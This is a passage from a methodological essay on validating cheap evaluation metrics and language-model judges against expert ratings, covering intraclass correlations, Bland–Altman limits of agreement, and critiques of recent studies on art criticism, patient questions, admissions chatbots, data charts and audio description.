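Rescaling the metric cannot fix a lack of variety in the quality of the test replies. The clinic could raise the ICC by adding some terrible replies to its test set, but this would not improve the metric. The clinic needs a test set as varied as the replies the metric will score in use. If those replies are all of similar quality, a low ICC is a good reason to expect that the metric will rank them poorly, even if its errors are small.

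### Negative values

An estimated intraclass correlation can be negative, even though a share of variance cannot, because the formulas subtract one mean square from another. The result falls below zero when the items differ less than expected from the noise. Liljequist and colleagues treat a negative ICC(1) as simply a bad estimate that arises by chance, especially with few subjects.

That explanation applies when all the raters are trying to measure the same quality. With one metric and one physician, the single-rater consistency coefficient has the same sign as their covariance, which can be truly negative. A metric that gives longer replies higher scores will rank replies backwards if the physician prefers short ones. More data can distinguish a real reversal from chance. If the true correlation is 0.2, about three in ten samples of ten replies will produce a negative value, but only about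 one in forty samples of a hundred replies will. If the reversal is real, the clinic could reverse the metric's scale, though it should first find out why worse replies score higher.

The size of a negative coefficient can be misleading when the coefficient is for an average of several raters' scores. If the single-rater value for two raters is −0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives −2 for their average rating, which is not a meaningful correlation.

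### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman think that an index between 0 and 1 is the wrong way to decide whether one method can replace another. They criticise Pearson's correlation because it grows with the range of the sample. They also consider a test of its significance irrelevant, because two methods designed to measure the same quantity will almost certainly be related. In one of their examples, two ways of estimating the gestational age of newborn babies had a correlation of 0.85, but babies estimated at 35 weeks by one method ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other.

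They propose working with the differences between the two methods. Let d be the average difference and s the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between

d − 2s and d + 2s

which Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement. (The exact multiplier is 1.96.) In the eight-reply example above, d is 2 and s is 1.07, so the limits are −0.1 and 4.1. The metric will usually score a reply somewhere between the physician's own mark and four points above it. After the clinic subtracts the two-point offset, the limits become −2.1 and 2.1. The ICC for absolute agreement is now 0.92, "excellent" by all three sets of bands, but the metric can still miss the physician's mark by twice the difference that the clinic said it would tolerate.

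The limits are estimates, with a standard error of about √(3s²/n). For eight replies, this is 0.65 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the upper limit of 4.1 runs from about 2.6 to 5.7.

The two statistics contrast just as sharply for the flow meters. The ICC of 0.94 is excellent by any of the bands, but the limits of agreement are −80 and 76 litres a minute, which Bland and Altman call unacceptable for clinical purposes. The mini meter's agreement is still unacceptable after allowing for sampling error, because even the most optimistic ends of the confidence intervals put the limits at −45 and 41. Their example of good agreement compares two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, where the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, narrow enough for the new method to replace the old.

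Bland and Altman also plot each difference against the average of the two measurements. If a metric compresses its scores, the points would follow a slope. A slope can also appear when one set of scores is noisier than the other, so it does not prove that the scale is wrong. In other data, the differences spread out as the measurements grow. Taking logarithms can help, and the limits of agreement then become percentages. In Bland and Altman's example, two measurements of how the heart muscle shortens could differ by 20% in one direction and 27% in the other.

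On a four-point rating scale, differences can only be whole numbers from −3 to 3, so their distribution is far from normal. The clinic can instead report the share of replies on which the metric and the physician differ by no more than the tolerable amount.

### The case for and against the ICC

In 1990 Bland and Altman extended their criticism to the ICC in a note on its use for comparing two methods. They objected that it, too, depends on how much the subjects vary, and that it treats the methods as interchangeable when the study is meant to compare them. *Quantifying an Agreement Study* lists similar objections to agreement indices in general. An index has no connection to the scale of measurement or the size of allowable error, and the same value means different things in different experiments. The paper describes a trend towards methods that, like the limits of agreement, give an interval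 in the original units.

Defenders of the ICC reply that it measures something different from the Bland–Altman plot. Koo and Li consider the plot a less than ideal measure of reliability because it analyses agreement, while in their view a reliability measure should reflect both agreement and correlation. *A comprehensive guideline for Bland-Altman and intra class correlation calculations* likewise uses the ICC for reliability and the plot for agreement. Rankin concludes that neither gives enough information alone and recommends using both.

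The radiologists' marks show why the limits of agreement are not enough by themselves. Suppose a program gives every answer a 4 for understandability without reading it. It would disagree with only one of the 90 marks for Claude's answers, and its limits of agreement would be about −0.2 and 0.2 on a four-point scale, which is within any sensible tolerance. Its ICC would be zero, which correctly reflects that the program cannot tell a clear answer from a confusing one.

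The disagreement is therefore about whether a measure of agreement should depend on how much the items vary. It should if the clinic wants to rank replies or study what makes some better than others, because a one-point error matters more when the replies differ by two points than when they differ by eight. If a patient or physician will read an individual score, the size of the error in points matters however much the replies differ. Bland and Altman's objection is strongest in this case because they were concerned with replacing one measurement with another, as when a metric's score replaces a physician's. Readers can't work out the size of that error from an ICC published without the standard deviation of the scores or the differences.

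### Whether a metric is a rater at all

An ICC for several physicians estimates how well scores from one physician would generalise to others in the same population. Ten Hove and colleagues argue against treating raters as fixed because the ICC serves this purpose. They write that the raters in a study are seldom the only possible ones, and that few studies have the resources for every rater to score every subject. They add that if a study did include the whole population of raters, it would be unclear what the ICC generalises to.

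The practical points reverse for a word-overlap program, because the clinic will use only that program and it can score every reply. But generalising is more awkward, because the program is not a sample from any population of programs. Ten Hove and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which two parents rate their own child. The parents are irreplaceable and nobody wants to generalise from their ratings to those of other parents, so the study isn't one of interrater reliability. The same reasoning applies to the program. An ICC between its scores and a physician's can still describe how close the two sets of scores are, but calling it interrater reliability suggests a generalisation that the data cannot support.

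It is less clear whether to treat a language-model judge as a fixed or random rater. Ten Hove and colleagues treat raters as random even when their group changes slowly, and companies replace their models. For example, Arens and colleagues trained OpenAI's Curie to write their summaries, but OpenAI withdrew it before their paper appeared. A clinic might reasonably think of its judge as one of a series of versions, or as one of many possible combinations of model and prompt. It would then need to test several.

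Arens and colleagues had two judges but declined to calculate interrater reliability because "LLMs are not human raters". That reason is not sufficient, since Bland and Altman's method needs only two measurements of the same items, and they applied it to flow meters. The judges in the eye-clinic study rated the same reports as the physicians, so their ratings could have been compared report by report.

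Instead, Arens and colleagues compared the share of ratings in the top two categories, which was 52% for the judges and 66% for the physicians, and described the two as generally aligned. These figures pool four questions, and the gap was larger for medical correctness, where 57% of the physicians' ratings but only 35% of the judges' were in the top two categories. Even if the percentages had been identical, the judges and the physicians could have approved of different summaries.

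The opposite mistake is to add the metric to the panel as if it were another physician. Suppose three physicians give identical marks, and a metric's scores have the same variance as theirs but no correlation with them. ICC(C,1) for all four raters is 0.5, because three of the six pairs correlate perfectly and the other three have no correlation. The coefficient for the average of the four is 0.8, which is "good" or "excellent" depending on the bands used, even though the metric adds only noise. The clinic can avoid this by calculating the physicians' reliability without the metric and then comparing the metric's scores with the physicians' average.

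## A case study of keyword metrics for art criticism

Art criticism is a hard test for keyword metrics because an empty critique and a perceptive one can share most of their vocabulary. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2026) compares four lightweight metrics with a language-model judge and human ratings. The metrics' ICCs with the judge ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, and Yu and colleagues conclude that automated metrics are unreliable proxies for cultural depth. That conclusion is mostly right, but the ICCs are weak evidence for it.

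### Fifteen models and 294 artworks

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. In November 2025 Yu and colleagues had 15 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write critiques of 294 artworks in Chinese and English. The works came from six traditions (Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian), with 46 to 50 from each. Four attempts failed, which left 4,406 critiques.

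The prompt required five levels of interpretation. L1 is what the picture looks like, L2 how the artist made it, L3 what its motifs symbolise, L4 its place in history, and L5 the philosophy of art behind it. In the paper's example, a model describes a Yuan dynasty landscape as misty mountains in ink wash, which covers only L1 and L2. The expert connects the pine with scholarly integrity, the composition with the painter Ni Zan, and the empty space with Daoist thought.

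Each level is divided into dimensions specific to a tradition. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026, *VULCA-Bench*) built the lists by surveying established frameworks, such as Xie He's Six Principles for Chinese painting and *rasa* theory for Indian art, tagging a sample of expert critiques, and revising the result twice with trained annotators. The Chinese list has 30 dimensions, from composition and negative space at L1 to *qiyun shengdong* ("spirit resonance") at L5. The six traditions in the metric study have 165 dimensions in all. Specialists with at least ten years' experience in the relevant tradition wrote the expert critiques.

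### Four metrics that never use the painting

The first metric, keyword coverage, is the share of a tradition's dimensions for which the program finds a matching keyword:

coverage = dimensions detected / dimensions in the tradition's list

Vocabulary similarity compares the critique's words with the tradition's vocabulary. The program turns each into a list of TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that occur often in a text but rarely in other texts. If c is the critique's list and k the tradition's, the metric is the cosine of the angle between them:

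similarity = (c · k) / (|c| |k|)

The paper's appendix defines this metric more simply, as the share of expected terms that appear in the critique. The two definitions can give different scores because adding irrelevant words lowers the cosine similarity but not the share of expected terms found.

Keyword depth gives more credit for higher levels:

depth = sum of ℓ/15 over the levels ℓ that the critique covers

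The weights run from 1/15 for L1 to 5/15 for L5 and add up to 1. L3 to L5 account for 80% of the total, and the metric can take only 16 different values.

The fourth metric, which the paper calls linguistic quality, depends on length and the number of sentences:

length score = min(1, length / maximum length) × sentences / (sentences + ε)

The symbol ε usually stands for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If it does here, the second factor is almost exactly 1 for any critique, and the metric measures only length, up to a cap.

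All four formulas produce a ratio between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues convert it to the judge's scale with

score = 1 + 4 × ratio

A critique that mentions 15 of the 30 Chinese dimensions therefore gets a 3. The formula puts the metrics and the judge on the same range, but that is no reason to think an expert would also give the critique a 3.

An invented critique shows how little the metrics require: "The composition is balanced and the ink gradation is subtle. The symbolic meaning is profound, the dynastic style is unmistakable, and the whole painting is full of *qiyun*." These sentences could describe thousands of paintings. If the program looks for the names of the dimensions, they contain one keyword at each level and earn the maximum depth score of 5. Coverage is low, at 5 of 30 dimensions or 1.67 points, but further compliments to the brushstrokes, the seals or the artist's lineage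 would add 0.13 points each. A sentence arguing that the lone pine stands for a scholar's refusal to serve the Mongol court would count only towards L3 and earn a depth score of 1.8.

The program also never uses the painting, only the critique and the name of the tradition, so a critique keeps the same scores if someone attaches it to a different Chinese painting. A false claim about the pine scores as high as a true one. This is the best argument that the metrics measure something other than cultural understanding, and it depends only on the formulas, not on any ICC.

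### Agreement with the judge

The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each critique from 1 to 5 on coverage of the levels, alignment with the culture, depth of interpretation, factual accuracy and quality of writing, and the overall score is the mean of the five. For the main results, it also received an expert's critique of the same work, cut to 1,200 characters in each language. It evidently used this reference, because the average score fell from 3.26 to 2.14 when Yu and colleagues swapped in an expert critique from the wrong culture.

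They then calculated ICC(2,1), the single-rater coefficient for absolute agreement, between each metric and the judge. The last column below gives each metric's correlation with human scores on a separate set of 450 items.

| Metric | Metric's mean | Judge's mean | Gap | ICC(2,1) with judge | 95% interval | Pearson r with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword coverage | 4.12 | 3.27 | +0.85 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.53 |
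| Vocabulary similarity | 2.89 | 3.96 | −1.07 | 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Keyword depth | 3.02 | 3.91 | −0.89 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Length score | 3.85 | 4.32 | −0.47 | −0.17 | −0.20 to −0.13 | 0.27 |

The intervals are narrow because there are many critiques. They are probably too narrow, since the critiques share 294 artworks and 15 authors and are therefore not independent. However, sampling error is not the main difficulty in interpreting these ICCs.

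The ICCs measure agreement with a language-model judge, which is another automated metric rather than an expert. Only the right-hand column uses human scores, and the results there look much better. Keyword coverage has almost no agreement with the judge but the highest correlation with the human scores.

### How much of the low agreement comes from the rescaling

Part of the low agreement comes from the gaps between the averages. If both sets of scores have standard deviation s, correlation r and a difference in means of d, the two-rater formula becomes, for a large sample,

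ICC(A,1) = 2rs² / (2s² + d²)

Suppose s is 0.5. For keyword coverage, d is 0.85, so even a perfect correlation would give an ICC of only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7225), or 0.41, which is still "poor" by Koo and Li's bands. Dividing each reported ICC by the maximum for its metric gives the correlation that would have produced it.

| Metric | Highest ICC the gap allows | Correlation implied by the reported ICC |
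|---|---|---|
| Keyword coverage | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Vocabulary similarity | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Keyword depth | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Length score | 0.69 | −0.24 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is reasonable for the judge. The effect sizes Yu and colleagues report for differences between Chinese and Western art imply standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.69 for the judge's marks on these four criteria. The spread also can't be much smaller than 0.5, because with a gap of 1.07 points, vocabulary similarity could reach an ICC of 0.17 only if the standard deviations were at least about 0.35.

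Under this assumption, vocabulary similarity and keyword depth correlate moderately well with the judge's scores, and their ICCs are low mainly because their average scores are about a point below the judge's. A rescaling formula that removed this difference would have raised the ICCs to about 0.57 and 0.46 without changing the metrics, so the reported values of 0.17 and 0.18 are weak evidence about what the metrics measure.

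The gap doesn't explain the other two values. Keyword coverage has an ICC of 0.02, so it must be almost unrelated to the judge's coverage marks. The length score's ICC is negative, which a gap alone cannot cause, so the judge must have tended to give shorter critiques higher marks for quality. The humans weakly tended to do the opposite, as their scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the length score.

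### Several averages for the same judge

The result for keyword coverage depends on a judge mean of 3.27, which is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. In the main results, Claude's average coverage mark is 4.50 for twelve of the fifteen models and at least 4.42 for the others, so the overall mean is about 4.49. In a third comparison, by culture, the marks are 3.94 for Chinese art and 4.25 for Western art.

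The 3.27 may come from a smaller experiment in which Claude and GPT-5 marked the same 150 critiques. Claude's means were 3.27 for coverage, 3.96 for alignment, 3.91 for depth and 4.32 for quality, the same four numbers as in the ICC comparison. But the reported confidence intervals are about ±0.03, which fits the full 4,406, whereas 150 critiques would give intervals of about ±0.16. The means and the ICCs may therefore come from different samples.

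Yu and colleagues interpret the gap of +0.85 as evidence that keyword matching overestimates coverage. If the judge's mean is 4.49, however, the gap is −0.37 and keyword matching underestimates coverage. The other three metrics would still score too low, by 1.50, 1.43 and 0.59 points. Only a recalculation from the raw scores could establish which gaps are correct and whether keyword matching overestimates or underestimates coverage.

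The main results would also make the judge a poor standard for coverage. If nearly every critique gets the same coverage mark, no metric can correlate with that mark, however well it measures coverage.

### What the human scores add

A correlation of 0.53 means that a straight-line prediction from keyword coverage accounts for 28% of the variance in the human scores. A prediction from the length score accounts for 7%. Keyword coverage did better on the narrower task it was designed for, with a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of coverage on the 294 expert-written critiques.

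It is less clear whose critiques the humans rated in the set of 450. *VULCA-Bench* presents a human-scored subset of 450 as one phase of an audit of its dataset of expert-written critiques, and all but six of the 294 expert critiques overlap with the 450 items in the metric study. Yet when Yu and colleagues test their calibration on 152 of these items, the judge marks a model's critique of each one. If the human scores belong to the experts' critiques, the correlations measure how well the metrics rank experts rather than models. Every expert critique had to cover at least 70% of its tradition's dimensions, so coverage would also vary less among experts than among models, which tends to lower correlations.

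The experts agreed only modestly about quality. Each of the 450 items had two independent ratings, and the weighted kappa between them was 0.39. Kappa was 0.52 for L1 and L2 but 0.35 for L3 to L5, where experts can reasonably differ over a concept such as *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty.

Experts agreed far more about what a critique mentions. On a sample from the dataset, *VULCA-Bench* reports a kappa of 0.77 for whether a critique covers a given dimension, and an ICC(2,1) of 0.85 for the number of dimensions covered. Keyword coverage is an attempt to automate this easier task. The difference between the two kappas supports the view that mentioning a dimension and interpreting it well are distinct qualities. It is better evidence than the metrics' ICCs with Claude because it comes from experts.

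### Whether the judge is better

Yu and colleagues recommend using the judge as the main score and keeping the metrics as warning signs. Their comparison of the methods with human ratings seems to support this.

| Method | Spearman correlation with humans | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.81 | not given |
| Judge | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 40% metrics, 60% judge | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Four metrics combined | 0.38 | 0.83 |
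| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | not given |

The judge clearly outperforms the four metrics combined. But the combination is a weak baseline, since keyword coverage alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.53, and adding a length score probably made it worse. The coefficients for keyword coverage and the combination are not strictly comparable, but they differ enough to suggest that the weights were poor.

The judge has no demonstrated advantage over keyword counting on coverage alone. Its coverage marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with human coverage marks on 298 items, and keyword coverage had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 on the 294 expert critiques. The samples and coefficients differ, so these numbers don't show that keyword counting is better either. A fair test would score the same critiques with both methods and compare the scores with the same experts' marks.

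BERTScore, also a lightweight metric, has the highest correlation in the table. Yu and colleagues set it aside because it requires an expert critique of every artwork, gives no separate marks for the five criteria, and can be gamed. The first objection is sound for new artworks, but in the main results the judge received an expert critique too. Its correlation of 0.81 may be inflated, though. If the rated texts include the expert critiques themselves, BERTScore would have compared some of them with identical text. Until someone rules this out, the result is a reason to test reference-based metrics properly on art criticism and to doubt the paper's general statement about automated metrics.

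The errors of 0.43 and 0.83 also favour the judge for a reason unrelated to understanding. Part of the metrics' error is an offset caused by the arbitrary rescaling, which the study did not correct by fitting their scores to the human scores. It did fit the judge's scores, using isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing curve that best predicts human scores from the judge's. On the 298 items used for fitting, this cut the error by 47.6%. On the 152 held-out items, it cut the error by only 5.2%, or roughly 0.02 points on the five-point scale, and made the judge less accurate for Islamic and Indian art. The same procedure would probably help the metrics more, because they have larger offsets to remove.

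### Two judges that disagree

The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Claude and GPT-5 had an ICC of −0.50 on the 150 critiques they both scored, and their overall means were 3.80 and 3.05. Claude scored Western art 0.21 points higher than Chinese art, while GPT-5's gap was 0.01. Yu and colleagues attribute the negative ICC to incompatible scales and cite it as a reason to use one judge instead of averaging two.

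A difference in scale cannot make ICC(2,1) negative, however. The coefficient is negative only if the critiques one judge prefers tend to get lower marks from the other. Even then, −0.50 is hard to reach, because with a gap of 0.75 points it would require standard deviations of at least 0.53. At exactly 0.53, the judges would have to rank the critiques in perfectly opposite order.

One possible explanation is that the software calculated the one-way coefficient, ICC(1), which does turn negative when two raters have very different averages. ICC(1) would be −0.50 for two judges with unrelated marks and standard deviations of about 0.38, or for two judges with positively correlated marks and a smaller spread. This is a guess, because the paper names ICC(2,1), but ICC(1) would fit the explanation about scales better.

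Other pairs of judges also agreed poorly, with ICCs from −0.29 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet to 0.12 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Vocabulary similarity and keyword depth agreed with Claude Opus more closely than any of these pairs did with each other, with ICCs of 0.17 and 0.18. If a low ICC proved that a metric measures the wrong construct, it would also prove that at least one judge in each pair does. There is some evidence that judges can agree on rank order, since the open-weight model GLM-4V-Flash had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with Claude across 290 shared evaluations.

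### What the metrics are good for

The metrics still can't be used as scores on the experts' scale. A coverage score of 4 means the program found keywords for three quarters of the dimensions, and nothing in the study suggests an expert would give the critique a 4. Fitting the scores to human ratings could correct the average, but the program still couldn't distinguish a true interpretation from a false one. A developer who trained a model to raise these scores would probably get longer critiques with more technical terms.

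The correlations with human scores show some usable signal. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.53 means that about 68% of pairs of critiques are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge's Kendall correlation of 0.58 corresponds to about 79%. A museum with 10,000 generated captions and no budget for a judge might reasonably use keyword coverage to decide which captions an expert should read first, after checking that the correlation holds for captions.

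Adding the metrics to a judge's score is harder to justify. Giving them 40% of the weight lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.76 to 0.67. Yu and colleagues defend the mixture as protection against fluent but shallow templates, and they flag a critique if the metrics' score exceeds the judge's by more than 0.2 points. In a test based on 50 human-verified template-like critiques, this rule caught 74% of them, and 82% of its flags were correct. A threshold of 0.1 caught 94%, but only 61% of its flags were correct.

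## Studies correlating inexpensive metrics with expert scores

In most recent studies, metrics that measure similarity to a reference answer correlate weakly with experts' ratings of single answers. Some equally inexpensive programs follow human ratings much more closely because they check the property that people are rating. A metric that correlates weakly on single answers can still rank whole systems well if its errors don't favour one system over another.

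### Rare diseases, diagnoses and university admissions

Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, tested four similarity metrics on answers to questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare diseases in which the lymphatic system develops abnormally. Seven language models each answered 25 questions. Three specialist physicians rated the 175 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians agreed closely, with an ICC(2,1) of 0.85, and Zhao and colleagues used the average of their ratings as the standard. GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the researchers used them as references and scored the other six models' 150 answers with the metrics.

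| Method | Spearman correlation with physicians | Same judge without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.24 | |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | |
| BLEU | 0.36 | |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B judge | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 judge | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA 3.3 judge | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 judge | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 judge | 0.76 | 0.69 |

ROUGE-L is the version of ROUGE that finds the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

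If the 150 answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.08 to 0.39 for METEOR, 0.26 to 0.53 for BERTScore and 0.68 to 0.82 for the GPT-4 judge. The order of the four similarity metrics is therefore uncertain, but the GPT-4 judge clearly had a higher correlation than any of them. GPT-4 had an advantage because it compared the answers with references it had written itself. Its correlation was still 0.69 without those references (0.66 according to the paper's text), so the advantage can't explain most of the gap.

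An older study, *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found even weaker correlations. GPT-3.5 suggested 768 diagnoses from 186 hospital progress notes. Physicians and other medical professionals rated the diagnoses for plausibility, specificity and omissions, resolving disagreements until kappa reached at least 0.70. Ten metrics compared the model's diagnoses with those recorded in the notes. Their Spearman correlations with the ratings ranged from −0.18 to 0.19, with ROUGE-L at 0.11.

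SapBERT, which compares embeddings from a model trained on a large medical vocabulary, had the highest correlation, and Croxford and colleagues conclude that metrics need medical knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because SapBERT was not significantly better than ROUGE-L, and clinicalBLEURT, a metric trained on clinical notes, had the lowest correlation. The references may also have lowered the correlations. The prompt asked GPT-3.5 for possible diagnoses, direct and indirect, while each reference listed what the patient's own physician had written down, so a reasonable extra diagnosis would lower the similarity score without being a mistake.

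Croxford and colleagues also applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than the other. They found no significant difference between SapBERT's scores and the human ratings (p = 0.78), even though the correlation between them was only 0.19. The test doesn't measure whether the two sets of scores rank the answers in the same order.

Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, used the same test. They put 113 questions about admission to the Krakow University of Economics to five language models in three configurations each, and scored the 1,695 answers with ROUGE, BERTScore and a language-model judge. Experts then rated the answers from one configuration of each model, 565 in all, from 1 to 5. The paper gives the panel's size as four in one place and three in another. Every metric's scores differed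 significantly from the experts' ratings. The difference was least significant for the judge (p = 0.01), and Balsamski and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees best with experts. They report no correlations. A metric that always scored slightly too low would fail their test even if it ranked every answer correctly.

Their published averages allow a rough check. The expert figure is the share of the maximum possible marks.

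| Model | Experts | ROUGE | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 0.598 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.598 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.573 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.535 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.472 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The experts distinguished between the models in nine of the ten pairs. ROUGE and BERTScore each ranked five of those nine pairs in the same order as the experts, about as many as expected by chance. The judge agreed with the experts on five pairs, reversed three, and tied one.

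All three metrics ranked GPT-4o first, but the experts ranked it fourth. It replied "I don't know" to 62 of the 113 questions, and the experts gave 64 of its answers the lowest mark. The judge scored fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance, so it may have given decent marks to honest but useless replies. The high ROUGE score must have a different cause, perhaps that GPT-4o's other answers stayed close to the wording of the references.

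Balsamski and colleagues also note which metric's average came closest to the experts' for each model, but the scales make this comparison meaningless. The experts' average can't fall below 0.2, because the lowest mark is 1 out of 5, and BERTScore averaged between 0.57 and 0.81 for every configuration.

### How a dangerous answer outscores a safe one

People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose a patient asks two clinic chatbots how to take it, and the pharmacist's model answer is "Take one 10 mg methotrexate tablet once a week." One chatbot replies "Take one 10 mg methotrexate tablet once a day." The other replies "Swallow your weekly dose, a single 10 mg pill, every Monday."

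A simple overlap score combines precision and recall as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the reply + words in the model answer)

The dangerous reply and the model answer have nine words each and share eight, so F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. The safe reply has eleven words and shares only "a", "10" and "mg" with the model answer, so F1 is 6/20, or 0.30. Matching longer sequences of words widens the gap.

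| Reply | Single words | Pairs of adjacent words | Longest common sequence (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (once a day) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Safe (every Monday) | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The safe reply scores poorly because it is a paraphrase. "Swallow" means the same as "take" here, and "weekly" the same as "once a week", but the program counts each as a miss. METEOR would recover one word by matching "pill" with "tablet" if its list of synonyms includes them.

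The dangerous reply scores well because its mistake, like the missing "not" in the ibuprofen example, changes only one word. The program treats replacing "week" with "day" as no worse than replacing "tablet" with "pill", because it has no information about which words matter. The mistake also becomes harder to detect as answers get longer. In a 200-word reply, it would lower precision by half a percentage point.

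Embeddings solve only part of this problem. BERTScore gives partial credit for related words, which raises the safe reply's score, but it also gives partial credit when a reply confuses "day" with "week". Zhao and colleagues suggest that general-purpose embeddings may also represent rare disease concepts poorly.

Keyword counts fail because a writer can include the right words but use them incorrectly. The reply "Take one 10 mg methotrexate tablet once a day, every day of the week" contains all nine words of the model answer, so its recall is perfect, but it is at least as dangerous as the shorter version.

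The five extra words also show how length can inflate a score. Adding words can never lower recall, so recall-based metrics tend to give long replies higher scores whether or not the additions are useful. Length may matter much less to experts. In the rare-disease study, the physicians' ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with answer length.

Finally, one reference answer can't cover every good answer. If the patient mentions having taken a tablet yesterday, the best reply might be "Don't take another until next week", which shares only two words with the reference. The pharmacist could write several references for each question, but patients would still phrase their questions in unexpected ways and need answers that the references didn't cover.

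These faults can make a score too high or too low. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) tests how well metrics measure whether a simplified legal sentence has kept its legal meaning. It reports Pearson correlations with human ratings from −0.05 to 0.74, depending on the metric. Every metric except the paper's own regularly gave higher scores than people did. Scoring too high is worse than scoring too low because it lets bad simplifications through.

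### Cheap checks against the facts

Inexpensive programs can measure more than similarity to a reference. In *LEXARA-RF*, Palani and Setlur (2026) evaluated chatbots that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation. Two trained practitioners had rated 120 responses from 0 to 100 on each of several criteria. Palani and Setlur then scored the responses on 13 criteria without reference answers, using only the question, the conversation, the data and the response.

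For the criterion they call data fidelity, a program recalculates the chart's numbers from the original data. The score is

data fidelity = 0.2s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 0.3s₃

where s₁ measures whether the chart uses fields and operations that make sense for the data, s₂ whether the recalculated numbers match, and s₃ whether the chart shows what the user asked for. If s₁ is below 50, it becomes the whole score. Another criterion, filter accuracy, is

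100 × matched filters / requested filters − 25 × missing filters − 15 × extra filters

If a user asks for 2023 sales in Texas and the chart shows 2023 sales for every state, it matches one filter and misses the other, so it scores 50 − 25 = 25. A chart that applies both filters plus an unrequested one scores 85. The penalty for an extra filter is smaller because it narrows the result, while a missing filter leaves part of the question unaddressed.

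| Method | Spearman correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 |
| Language-model judges with rubrics | 0.42 to 0.52 |
| Checks run against the data | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The checks did better than the judges, and running all 13 metrics on the 120 responses cost about $5 in fees. The comparison somewhat favors the checks, because they covered criteria with clearer right answers, such as filters and sorting, while the judges scored insight and coherence. Nobody tested both methods on the same criterion. The two practitioners had also trained in the framework that the metrics' criteria come from, so outside experts might agree with the metrics less.

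Palani and Setlur also compared each metric with an earlier version that used references. For 11 of the 13 metrics, the two versions' correlations with expert scores did not differ significantly, but 120 responses are too few to rule out a modest difference. They estimate that detecting a difference of 0.05 between correlations would take about 400 responses.

Two annotators examined 36 responses that the two versions scored very differently. In 44% of them, the response was a valid alternative to the reference, and in another 32% the scores differed because of phrasing. The new metrics were wrong in only the remaining 24%. The 36 cases are not a random sample, but they support the argument that scoring against a single reference often penalises good answers.

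A reference can mislead a language-model judge as well. Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, studied audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Seven blind or low-vision people each rated generated descriptions of four videos, for 28 ratings in all. One judge scored the descriptions' accuracy against a professional's description of the same video, and its scores had a correlation of −0.26 with the listeners' accuracy ratings. A second judge received the video and its transcript instead, and its scores had a correlation of 0.24.

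Venugopalan and colleagues attribute the negative correlation partly to the reference, because the first judge penalised correct details that the professional had left out. This is plausible, since a five-minute video can be described well in many ways. But neither correlation is significant. The 95% intervals are roughly −0.58 to 0.12 and −0.14 to 0.57, and they don't account for each person having contributed four ratings. The second judge was also given the video instead of the reference, so the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

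The listeners were the intended audience for audio description, not experts in it. They couldn't check the descriptions against the picture, so their accuracy ratings reflect whether a description sounded plausible and consistent. Their ratings of how descriptive the narration was are stronger evidence, because listeners could judge this more easily. These ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the reference-based judge and 0.58 with the other judge.

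Two of the study's metrics need no judge. A program measures how many seconds of narration overlap with speech in the video and how long the remaining silences last. Sighted raters, also not experts, scored 42 videos for the same two problems. The correlations were −0.47 for overlap and −0.42 for silence. A good metric should correlate negatively with the ratings, since more seconds of either problem should mean a lower rating.

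The overlap metric failed with the blind listeners, with a correlation of 0.13. Their video player cut off the narration whenever speech began, so they never heard the overlap that the metric measured. The metric was useful for the other group, whom the overlap did affect.

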